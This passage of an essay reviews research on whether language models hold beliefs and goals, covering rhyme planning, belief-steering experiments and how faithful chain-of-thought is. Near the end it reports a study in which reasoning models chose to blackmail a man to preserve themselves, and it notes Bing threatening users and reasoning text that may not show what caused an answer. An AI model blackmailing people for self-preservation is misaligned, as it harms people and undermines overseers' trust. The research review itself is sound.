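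A chatbot that role-plays may still act on beliefs and goals. An actor playing Hamlet doesn't want to kill the king. He wants to give a good performance, and he knows that the sword is blunt. We can set Hamlet's beliefs aside because the actor's own beliefs explain what happens on stage. But Shanahan and colleagues say that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down", which means there is no actor whose beliefs could explain the behavior instead. If a state for what the character takes to be true and a state for what the character wants combine inside the network to select the next word, that process is real even though the character is role-played.

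A novelist is a harder comparison, because she can work out what her heroine would do, given the heroine's beliefs and desires, without there being a second believer in her head. Language models also represent the beliefs of characters in this way. In one of Andreas's examples, a model continues a story about Pat, who has never seen a ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum. It writes that Pat expects the ball to land first, then adds that Pat is wrong. Pat's belief leads only to a sentence about Pat, but if a model writing as an assistant represents a file as missing, it may write a command that creates the file. The relevant beliefs are those of the character the model writes as, because they can guide what the model does. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between acting and role-playing an actor "starts to look a little moot".

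On this reasoning, role-play mostly changes whose action it is. It also counts against the model having the *general* system that HOT-3 requires, since a model that can write as either kind of encyclopedia author has several sets of beliefs and uses whichever one the text calls for. Role-play doesn't mean that an object has been chosen in twenty questions, however. "I've thought of something" is false of the character as well as the model, because neither has a state that functions as that belief.

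The role-play argument was originally about base models. Companies then use instructions and further training to give their chatbots a friendly, helpful character, which had mixed success at first. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and professed love for them. A model trained firmly into one character is a better candidate for HOT-3, since the same beliefs and aims would govern more of what it writes. But such a model may still not keep to its choices. The secret numbers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed even though both models are trained assistants.

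Training that targets the choice itself helps. Luo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to keep its later answers close to its first one. The share of turns on which its number changed fell from 37 to 14 per cent, although 95 per cent of conversations still contained a change. On his web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan accepts that models' present shortcomings as believers aren't inherent, and that overcoming them would gradually make it more legitimate to say that models literally have beliefs.

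### Rhymes chosen before the line

Twenty questions is a hard test for a hidden choice because nothing in the text favours one object over the others. Rhyming verse is an easier test because the end of the first line leaves only a few good endings for the second.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, where a model generates one word after another and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line, from planning, where it settles on "rabbit" first and writes a line that leads there. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

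The researchers trained a substitute network, with 30 million components called features, to imitate part of the model's internal calculations. Each feature is inactive on most text, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as rabbits or a particular sound. They traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit" and checked the result by steering the original model.

Features for the rhyming sound at the end of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the first word of the second line. The researchers then suppressed both words and strengthened a feature for "green" at one position in the text at a time. This changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break.

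The planned word affected the wording earlier in the line as well as the ending. The "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted either the "rabbit" or the "green" features, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

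The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their 30 million features may not include some of the planned words, or the model may not always plan. They also warn that the substitute network only approximates the model. They say their tracing method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

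This result is compatible with the failure at twenty questions. The same first line produces the same hidden states at the line break on every rerun, so the model doesn't need to store "rabbit" outside the text. When a user asks the model to think of any object, the text does far less to narrow the choice.

### Do models plan ahead?

Wu, Morris and Levine raised a rival explanation in 2024. A feature may be present because it helps the model predict the next token, and only happen to be useful for later ones. A carrot and a hungry man make rabbits a likely subject for the whole line, so a "rabbit" feature could help predict the next token from the start of the line without any planning.

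That doesn't fit the carrot poem very well. The rhyming sound activated "habit" alongside "rabbit", although carrots have nothing to do with habits, and neither word helps much in predicting the next word, "His". But the steering results can't settle the matter, because they show what the feature does once it is there, while the rival explanation concerns why training produced it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning as having a representation that causes the model both to produce a particular later word or idea (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). They asked five Qwen-3 models to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to predict the noun to get the article right. The largest model, with 14 billion weights, produced "an"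 in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always produced "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold made "an" more likely in cases where the models had gone wrong.

By this definition, the model plans. The rival explanation doesn't require planning, because the "accountant" feature helps the model predict "an", the next token, and then "accountant". The two sides are partly answering different questions. For belief-guided action, what a state does matters more than why it arose, so Hanna and Ameisen's definition is more useful here.

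The researchers' own models mostly failed the test on couplets. Partway through the second line, features that mark that the line is about to end become active, and the model retrieves the rhyming sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced that sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it set it up no better than the original words had.

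Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, copied hidden states from a poem with a different rhyme into models from three families. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, copying the state at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. In every other model, including one with 70 billion weights, it had almost no effect, and the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. Yet in the largest model of each family, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Ma and Rui note that this state may contain information about the rhyme that the model never uses.

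Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign of a plan at the line break in four much smaller models. Strengthening a word there usually made that word the first of the next line and didn't change the rhyme. Replacing the whole hidden state at the line break, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku finding extends, not a refutation, because his models were far smaller and he had to identify features differently. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports some planning even in the smallest models it covers, and more in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

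Some of this disagreement is about the word "planning". A model can carry a rhyming sound forward from the first line without having picked a word to end on, and it can pick a word without building the line towards it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model here with direct evidence of doing all three over a whole line. The Gemma result shows only that the line break controls the rhyme. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026, and both the Qwen and the probing results suggest that planning is more common in larger models.

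Training may also affect whether a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on existing text gives a model little reason to plan, because the text supplies "an" whether or not the model anticipated the word "accountant". A model trained on rewards has to continue from the words it wrote, so if it wrote "a", it may lose reward for the awkward sentence that follows.

### What a planned rhyme shows about goals

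The "rabbit" state in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the closest thing so far to a state that functions as a goal. It represents the line's planned ending and helps select words that lead there. When the researchers replaced it, the model used the same knowledge of English to reach a different ending. Its weights stayed fixed, so it changed course without retraining, which a rat acting from habit can't do.

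It is still a very small goal. It lasts for one line, and nothing outside the model responds to the words as the model writes them. The experiments also changed only the goal, while a full test of the combination of belief and goal would change a belief too. For example, researchers could state in the prompt that the poet pronounces "grab it" in an unusual way and check whether the planned ending changed to match.

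It would also help to test whether the model still reaches a rhyme when its line is disrupted. Suppose researchers let the model settle on "rabbit" and then began its second line for it with "He ate it with a knife and". The obvious next word is "fork", which doesn't rhyme. If the planned rhyme is just a forecast of how the line will end, the model should drop it and end the line at "fork". If it works as a goal, the model should find another way to rhyme, perhaps by adding "as was his habit". A human poet would also look for another rhyme, so that result wouldn't settle whether the goal belongs to the model or to a poet it is imitating.

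## A direct test of belief-guided answers: conflicting facts

The rhyming experiments changed what a model was aiming for without changing its knowledge. Researchers can also interfere with what the model takes to be true, most simply by contradicting it in the prompt. For example, a model has learned from its training text that the capital of France is Paris. Researchers tell it in the prompt that the capital is New York and ask it to name the capital.

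In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used conflicts like this to test HOT-3 in two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. They conclude that both have agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, which is a broader claim than their results support. They add that meeting an indicator doesn't prove consciousness.

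### What counts as a belief

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept that the model's hidden states represent in response to a prompt. In the example, "Paris" and "New York" are two competing beliefs. The definition deliberately leaves out truth. Much earlier work looked for hidden states that mark statements as true, which the researchers argue makes it hard to separate what is true from what the model represents as true. They prefer to identify beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour.

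The test treats the final answer as the model's action. The model is instructed to think freely, then write "Final answer:" and give only the answer. Everything before that marker counts as reasoning.

One set contains factual questions, each with a true answer and a false one that the prompt can suggest. The researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly when nothing contradicted it (16,936 out of 21,835 for Llama and 13,564 for Gemma), so that the false answer would conflict with the one the model would otherwise give. The other set uses sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". The model has to work out that "it" means the flower, and the wrong answer is the bee.

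### The belief dominance score

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use the model to decode its own hidden states, because nobody can tell by looking at the numbers in a state whether they represent, for example, Paris. They save the hidden states while the model writes its reasoning. Then they start a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and replace the hidden state of "x" with a saved one. The model continues the sentence as if the saved state belonged there. They repeat this at several layers of the second run. The saved state scores 1 for "Paris" if any of the continuations mentions Paris, and 0 otherwise.

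The belief dominance of a belief b is the share of hidden states that score 1 for it:

BD(b) = (1 / nL) Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Here n is the number of positions in the reasoning, L is the number of layers, hᵢₗ is the hidden state at position i and layer l, and ψ is the score of 1 or 0. To compare the two beliefs, the researchers subtract one from the other:

BDDiff = BD(true answer) − BD(false answer)

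The result lies between 1, where only the true answer turns up, and −1, where only the false one does.

Suppose the reasoning has six positions and the researchers look at four layers, giving 24 hidden states. Two of the positions yield neither city at any layer. The researchers leave such positions out because they dilute the signal, so 16 hidden states remain. If 10 of them yield "Paris" and 4 yield "New York", the scores are 10/16 = 0.625 and 4/16 = 0.25, a difference of 0.375 in favour of Paris. After a more persuasive prompt, the counts might be 5 for Paris and 11 for New York, which would make the difference −0.375.

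With all 24 states included, the first difference would have been 0.25, which is smaller but has the same sign. Similarly, when Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept every position in the real data, the trends were weaker but still there.

### What moves the score

The researchers ran 300 questions of each type with different additions to the prompt. For the factual questions, the median differences were:

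| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
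| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The most useful comparison is between a neutral mention and an assertion. A neutral prompt might read "Ankara is a city. What is the capital of Afghanistan?", which mentions the false answer without proposing it. This lowered Gemma's score only a little, while asserting the false answer made the score negative, so the word's presence alone doesn't explain the drop.

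An encyclopedia was more persuasive than Reddit, by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. Instructions about whom to trust had a larger effect, about 0.5 in Gemma and 0.14 in Llama. Llama was harder to persuade, and its median stayed on the side of the true answer throughout.

The pronoun sentences showed the same pattern with smaller effects. Changing the source moved the score by 0.07 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama, and changing the instruction moved it by 0.13 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. The researchers had expected this set to be harder because both candidates appear in the same sentence and their representations are difficult to separate.

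### Steering the answer

The score was also typically positive when a model gave the true answer and negative when it gave the false one. But the score and the answer might both depend on something else, so Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used steering to test whether one causes the other.

If the model has answered "Paris", for example, the researchers search the first half of its reasoning for a position where they can decode "New York" from a hidden state but can't decode "Paris" at any layer. They copy that state and restart the reasoning from there. At every tenth token, they add the copied state, multiplied by two, to the model's own hidden state, then scale the sum back to the original length. They stop adding it before the words "Final answer:".

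They then look at the scores that the network gives the two candidates as the next token, the same z that the formula for next-token probabilities uses:

margin = z(Paris) − z(New York)

They average the margin over five runs with steering and five without. Steering counts as a success if the margin moves towards the answer they injected. They tried this on 100 examples from each set:

| | Steered towards the false or implausible answer | Steered towards the true or plausible answer |
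|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 85.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama, facts | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemma, pronouns | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Llama, pronouns | 82.6% | 71.4% |

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50 per cent and conclude that belief dominance helps cause the answer.

### Can the models read their own scores?

The second clause of HOT-3 requires a system to monitor its own states and update its beliefs accordingly. The researchers tested for monitoring with a task adapted from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). They gave each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3, according to whether its own belief dominance on that question had been low, medium or high. The model then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.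 The highest accuracy was 0.54, which Llama reached on the false answers to factual questions. Llama did no better than chance on the pronoun sentences.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) retested this result in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They trained simple classifiers on the input representations of two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", before the network had processed them. The classifiers had no access to the rest of the prompt, so they could not detect a conflict. They still outperformed the models' own labels in all four comparisons on factual questions. In one comparison, Llama had scored 0.54 and a classifier scored 0.57, the same as always guessing the most common label. The models may simply have relied on something like how common a name is.

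Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had tried to rule this out by injecting a hidden state for the false answer while leaving the text unchanged. Gemma then predicted a high score for that answer on 47 per cent of questions, up from 17 per cent. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows the state affects the model's output, not that the model has introspective access to it. That seems right, since altering any hidden state that matters to a calculation will change the result.

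This does not undermine the results on belief and action. The objections to them below are new, except those credited to a named source.

### What a steering success amounts to

Steering can count as a success even if the model still gives the same answer nearly every time. Suppose the margin in favour of "Paris" over "New York" is 6 without steering and 5 with it. "Paris" is then about 400 times as likely as "New York" without steering (e⁶ ≈ 403) and about 150 times as likely with it (e⁵ ≈ 148), so the model will answer "Paris" nearly every time in both cases. The published success rates therefore show that the injected states have some influence on the answer, but not how often they change it.

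Fifty per cent may also be the wrong baseline. The researchers always steer towards the answer the model had *not* chosen, so any disturbance that makes the model less confident will tend to shrink the margin, which counts as a success. The disturbance may not be small, because at every tenth token a foreign state outweighs the model's own if the two are of similar length.

A fairer baseline would inject an equally strong hidden state for an unrelated city, such as Tokyo. If that moved the margin towards New York about half the time, the published rates would need no adjustment. If it did so 70 per cent of the time, they would show little effect beyond the baseline.

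### A word is not a belief

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipate the objection that their argument is circular because they define beliefs by their role in guiding the model and then find that beliefs guide the model. They reply that a belief in their sense guides the next steps of the text but may not systematically affect the final decision. This reply is fair, because a model could write at length about New York and then answer "Paris", and the experiments would have shown that.

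But a simpler explanation could also account for the link between score and answer. The model writes its reasoning before its answer, and the hidden state at a word usually carries information about that word. Suppose the reasoning is "The user says New York, but the capital is Paris. Paris is also the largest city." It mentions Paris twice and New York once, so anyone could predict the answer by counting. The belief dominance score may amount to much the same count, but with far more computation.

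The researchers got virtually the same results when they left out the last token before the answer. That rules out one version of this explanation, in which the score only reflects an answer the model is about to give, but the score could still reflect city names earlier in the reasoning. The researchers leave comparing the internal beliefs with the written text to future work. One way to do this would be to drop every position near a mention of either city and see whether the score still predicts the answer.

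Another difficulty is that a name, unlike a belief, can't be true or false. When a hidden state yields "New York", it might stand for the claim that New York is the capital, the fact that the user made that claim, or the thought that the user is wrong. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces the effect of a passing denial, as the researchers intended, but a model that argues against the claim for three sentences would still score highly for "New York".

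Research on other models suggests that this objection matters. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". The models answered "blue" when asked about Anna and "red" when asked about the world. The study found that the stored colour isn't labelled as belonging to Anna or to the world. The models separate the two through a process at the point of the question, which selects one value or the other. If Llama and Gemma work in a similar way, decoding the stored value misses the process that distinguishes a belief from a report of someone else's belief.

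### Believing and going along

The instruction to treat the user as authoritative contains no information about France. If quiz show contestants are told that the host's answer always counts as correct, a contestant who wants to win will say that the capital of France is New York if the host does, but will still believe it is Paris.

The instruction to trust the user lowered the score more than the encyclopedia did. Compared with a bare assertion of the false answer, adding the encyclopedia lowered Gemma's median from −0.35 to −0.40, and adding the instruction lowered it to −0.49. In Llama, the encyclopedia barely changed the score (0.21 to 0.20), while the instruction lowered it to 0.12. A score that measured only what the model takes to be true should hardly respond to such an instruction. The models may have treated it as evidence that this user is well informed, but the simpler reading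 is that the score reflects both what the model takes to be true and what it is about to say.

Philosophers call what the contestant does acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take the term from Michael Bratman, who distinguished it from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to the next, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can tell the two apart, because acceptance would also influence the output, occur across many subjects and be fairly consistent. They don't discuss belief dominance, but the point applies to it at least as strongly.

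More encouragingly, when Llama was told to trust the user, it gave the false answer with a lower score for that answer, and a higher score for the true one, than it did under the other prompts. The researchers suggest that some instructions lower the threshold for adopting a belief. The instruction may instead affect the answer in a way the score doesn't measure. In that case, the answer would depend both on what the model represents about France and on what it is supposed to do, as belief-guided action requires. This is only a hint, because the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

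### The missing goal

Apart from those instructions, the models' task is always to give the right answer. Because no goal varies independently of the facts, the experiment can't show whether a model would use a represented fact for a different purpose. The Othello experiments couldn't show this either. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also treat language models as agents from the start, citing earlier work, although agency is one of HOT-3's requirements. Each trial ends with the answer, and nothing outside the model responds to it.

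A small change to the steering experiment would go a long way towards fixing this. The researchers could ask two questions about the same fact:

1. Which of these is the capital of France, Paris or New York?
2. Which of these is *not* the capital of France, Paris or New York?

Suppose researchers inject the "New York" state in both cases. If the injected state changes what the model takes to be the capital, the first answer should move towards New York and the second towards Paris. If it only makes the words "New York" easier to produce, both answers should move towards New York. The published results fit either explanation. A shift towards Paris on the second question would be strong evidence that the injected state works as a belief, because the same state would push the two answers in opposite directions.

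### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a hidden state would have to be like for the word "belief" to be useful. They are looking for a way in which the model internally tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses that tag to work out what to write. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Belief dominance does unevenly on them:

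| Standard | What it requires | How belief dominance does |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tag is mostly right about things the model should know | The true answer leads when nothing contradicts it, but only on questions the model already gets right |
| Coherence | The tags are logically consistent and survive rephrasing, negation and joining with "and" | Not tested; a claim and its denial can yield the same word |
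| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | It works on facts, and much more weakly on pronouns |
| Use | The model uses the tag as a belief in deciding what to write | Steering gives some support, with the doubts above |

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues cite this work for the idea that beliefs guide behaviour, but that is only one of its four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein require all four because each is easy to satisfy alone. They describe a probe that Azaria and Mitchell trained to recognise true statements, which was more than 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. Adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced its accuracy to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negations, so the probe was not tracking truth. Coherence alone isn't enough either, because a probe could be fairly coherent if it tracked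 what most Westerners believe instead of what is true.

They warn that use is difficult to test for beliefs, partly because a belief's effect depends on the model's goals. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive both do better with accurate beliefs, but they write quite different things. Without knowing the model's aim, researchers can't predict how a change in belief should affect what it writes.

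Herrmann and Levinstein's own example avoids this problem by stating the aim in the prompt: it is raining, you don't want to get wet, and you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should choose the newspaper. This design is better than the one with Paris and New York because researchers alter a belief about umbrellas and do not inject the new answer, "newspaper".

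Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards to a range of models. They report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that steering along the directions their probes found reliably changes behaviour. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. On the face of it, this is better evidence for a belief role than decoded names are, because the researchers steered a representation of truth rather than of a particular answer. The evidence concerns the belief half of HOT-3's first clause and does not show what the beliefs combine with.

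### Does looking inside a model need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue more generally that researchers in this kind of work pick a hidden state, check it against a list of features that beliefs are supposed to have, and pay too little attention to how the whole system behaves in different settings. They borrow the argument from a 2017 article on neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues.

One of its examples is a weakly electric fish, which finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned only by watching fish hunt that such signals come mainly from other fish, and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would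 otherwise have missed.

For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the instructions, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They also want tests to be severe, meaning that a system without the ability being tested would almost certainly fail. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues vary the prompts, but the only behaviour they record is a short answer. A model would pass if steering merely made it favour the words "New York", so the test isn't severe by this standard.

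Herrmann and Levinstein reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024, recommending that researchers look inside models because behaviour offered so little evidence. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Models at the time also didn't plan over long periods or do much besides produce text. This last reason is somewhat weaker now that developers give models tools and long tasks.

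Behavioural evidence also has limits. Friedman and Duede praise an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models gave their views on a question, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then made a related choice, such as which kind of cutlery to use. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without mentioning beliefs. The result is useful for predicting what a model will do, but it can't establish whether a belief caused that behaviour.

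The two methods work better together. Researchers could inject the "New York" state into a model working as a travel agent and told to arrange a weekend in the capital of France for a client in London. A model that now takes New York to be the capital should search for long flights, check the rules for entering the United States and quote the hotel in dollars. The currency wouldn't change if the injection only made the words "New York" easier to produce.

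## Written reasoning before an answer: reasoning models

In the experiments on conflicting facts, researchers had to decode a model's beliefs from its hidden states. A reasoning model also writes down many of its premises before it answers, so anyone can read them, change one and see what happens to the answer. But the written reasoning may not influence the answer, because the model could settle on one early and then write the steps that usually go with it.

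### Deliberating in writing

Suppose a woman asks a model how to get to the hospital by nine as cheaply as possible. The bus costs £2 and a taxi costs £15. The model might write:

1. She wants to arrive by nine and spend as little as possible.
2. The bus leaves at 8.15 and takes 40 minutes, so it arrives at 8.55.
3. A taxi would be quicker but costs £13 more.
4. She should take the bus.

Line 1 is where a goal would appear, although this one came from the woman. Lines 2 and 3 are where beliefs would appear, and line 4 is the conclusion.

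Once the model has written "8.55", that time is part of its input in every later round. The network has a fixed number of layers in each round, so it helps to start from an arrival time it has already worked out. Line 2 can differ between runs because the program samples it. If the model mistakenly writes "9.05", the sensible conclusion is to take the taxi.

Changing the goal tests whether the model uses the belief and the goal together. If the woman doesn't mind being late and only wants to save money, she should take the bus whether it arrives at 8.55 or 9.05. The delay should change the answer only under her original goal.

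The probability of an answer a to a question q is an average over every chain of thought c that the model might write:

p(a | q) = Σ_c p(c | q) × p(a | q, c)

Suppose the model writes 8.55 in 80 per cent of runs and 9.05 in the rest. If it recommends the bus 95 per cent of the time after writing 8.55 and 10 per cent of the time after writing 9.05, it recommends the bus in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78 per cent of all runs. A model whose recommendation didn't depend on its text could also recommend the bus in 78 per cent of runs. Researchers can't tell these two models apart by counting answers, so they have to alter the text.

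Researchers can interfere with a model's written reasoning by making it state a premise it might otherwise leave out. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested models on logic problems whose premises contradict common knowledge. Models did better when the prompt made them begin by acknowledging that the premises were counterfactual. This opening also changed which parts of the reasoning most influenced the outcome, from recalled facts and expressions of doubt to plans and calculations.

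### Does the text cause the answer?

Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran some of the basic experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a chatbot with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They then cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems.

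The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent. When they replaced the whole chain of reasoning with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly, so the extra rounds of calculation don't explain why reasoning helps.

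The model mostly relied on its written reasoning where that reasoning improved its accuracy. Reasoning raised its accuracy on algebra from 28 to 43 per cent, while on the easiest science questions the model scored 96 per cent with or without reasoning. But written reasoning can evidently affect answers without making them more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent, yet cutting it short changed the answers more often than on any other set except algebra.

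In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) repeated the planted-mistake test on three small models from Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows the share of cases in which the model followed the planted error to a wrong answer.

| | School maths | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
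|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Before any tampering, Gemma's accuracy on the three sets was 86.5, 74.8 and 57.9 per cent, so it followed errors more often on the sets where it was less accurate. The type of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the question. A wrong number misled Gemma in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths and 64.5 per cent on long arithmetic problems. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, because in a random sample checked by hand, Gemma's rate was 24 per cent, compared with 44 per cent from the automatic labels. The hand-checked rate was still above the 15 per cent for general knowledge.

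When a model follows an error planted in its written reasoning, that text has clearly influenced its answer. Recovery from the error is harder to interpret, because the original question is still in the context window and it is reasonable to ignore an obvious mistake such as "2 + 3 = 7". The model may have made no use of its text, or it may have used the text and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another model sort the recoveries into these two kinds. That model classed between 4 and 89 per cent of them as silently ignoring the error, depending on its instructions.

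A planted sentence may also have little effect because the model would never have written it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with reasoning models in a fictional scenario where they could blackmail a man over an affair. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers then repeatedly restarted the reasoning from the same point until the model itself wrote a sentence with the same meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Tests with planted text, including those by Lanham and colleagues and by Jia and Mu, may therefore underestimate how much a model's own reasoning matters.

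Larger models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. At points throughout each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another model whether the text had reached an answer yet. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the text revealed an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

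Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the text reader's. A gap of 0 means that the text kept pace with the hidden states. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard science questions this model's text lagged somewhat behind its hidden states. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent on general knowledge and 30 per cent on science, with similar accuracy.

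### The sentences that matter

A long chain of thought can contain both filler and decisive steps. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the decisive ones in 20 attempts at hard maths problems by a 14-billion-weight reasoning model. The attempts averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, the researchers restarted the model 100 times from just before it. They kept the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning and compared the answers with those from runs that included the original sentence:

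importance = Σₐ p′(a) ln( p′(a) / p(a) )

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a with the sentence, and p′(a) is its probability without it. If a model gives the right answer in 80 per cent of runs with the sentence and 30 per cent without it, and we treat all wrong answers as a single answer, the sentence's importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. A sentence that doesn't change the probabilities has an importance of 0.

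One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in four bits, and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of eventually getting the problem right fell from the sixth sentence of its reasoning to the twelfth. It rose sharply in the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. The model then got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 bits, noticed the conflict with 20 and eventually found its mistake about leading zeros.

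Making the model answer immediately after the thirteenth sentence didn't show that the sentence was important, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet. Cutting reasoning short can therefore miss important sentences like this one. Across the 20 attempts, sentences that made a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered more than those that recalled facts or did the arithmetic. The model set itself a small goal, "Convert it to decimal", which organised nearly thirty sentences of work.

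A sentence can also state a goal without playing the goal role. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". They removed each of these and kept restarting the model until the idea no longer came back. The sentences had importance scores of only 0.001 to 0.003, where a change from 50 to 53 per cent in the probability of one of two outcomes would score about 0.002. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The experiment therefore gives little support for the conclusion that the model acted to save itself, which a reader would draw from the text alone. The model might still have had a goal that came from the instructions or lay in the hidden states, where deleting a sentence wouldn't remove it.

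### Does it report everything that caused the answer?

Suppose the woman adds that a professor she knows recommends the taxi. The model writes that the bus takes 50 minutes, concludes that she would be late and recommends the taxi. Its text caused the answer but leaves out the professor's recommendation, which caused the mistake about the bus. Conversely, a model could work out an answer in its hidden states and then write an accurate account of how it did so, which would have no effect on the answer.

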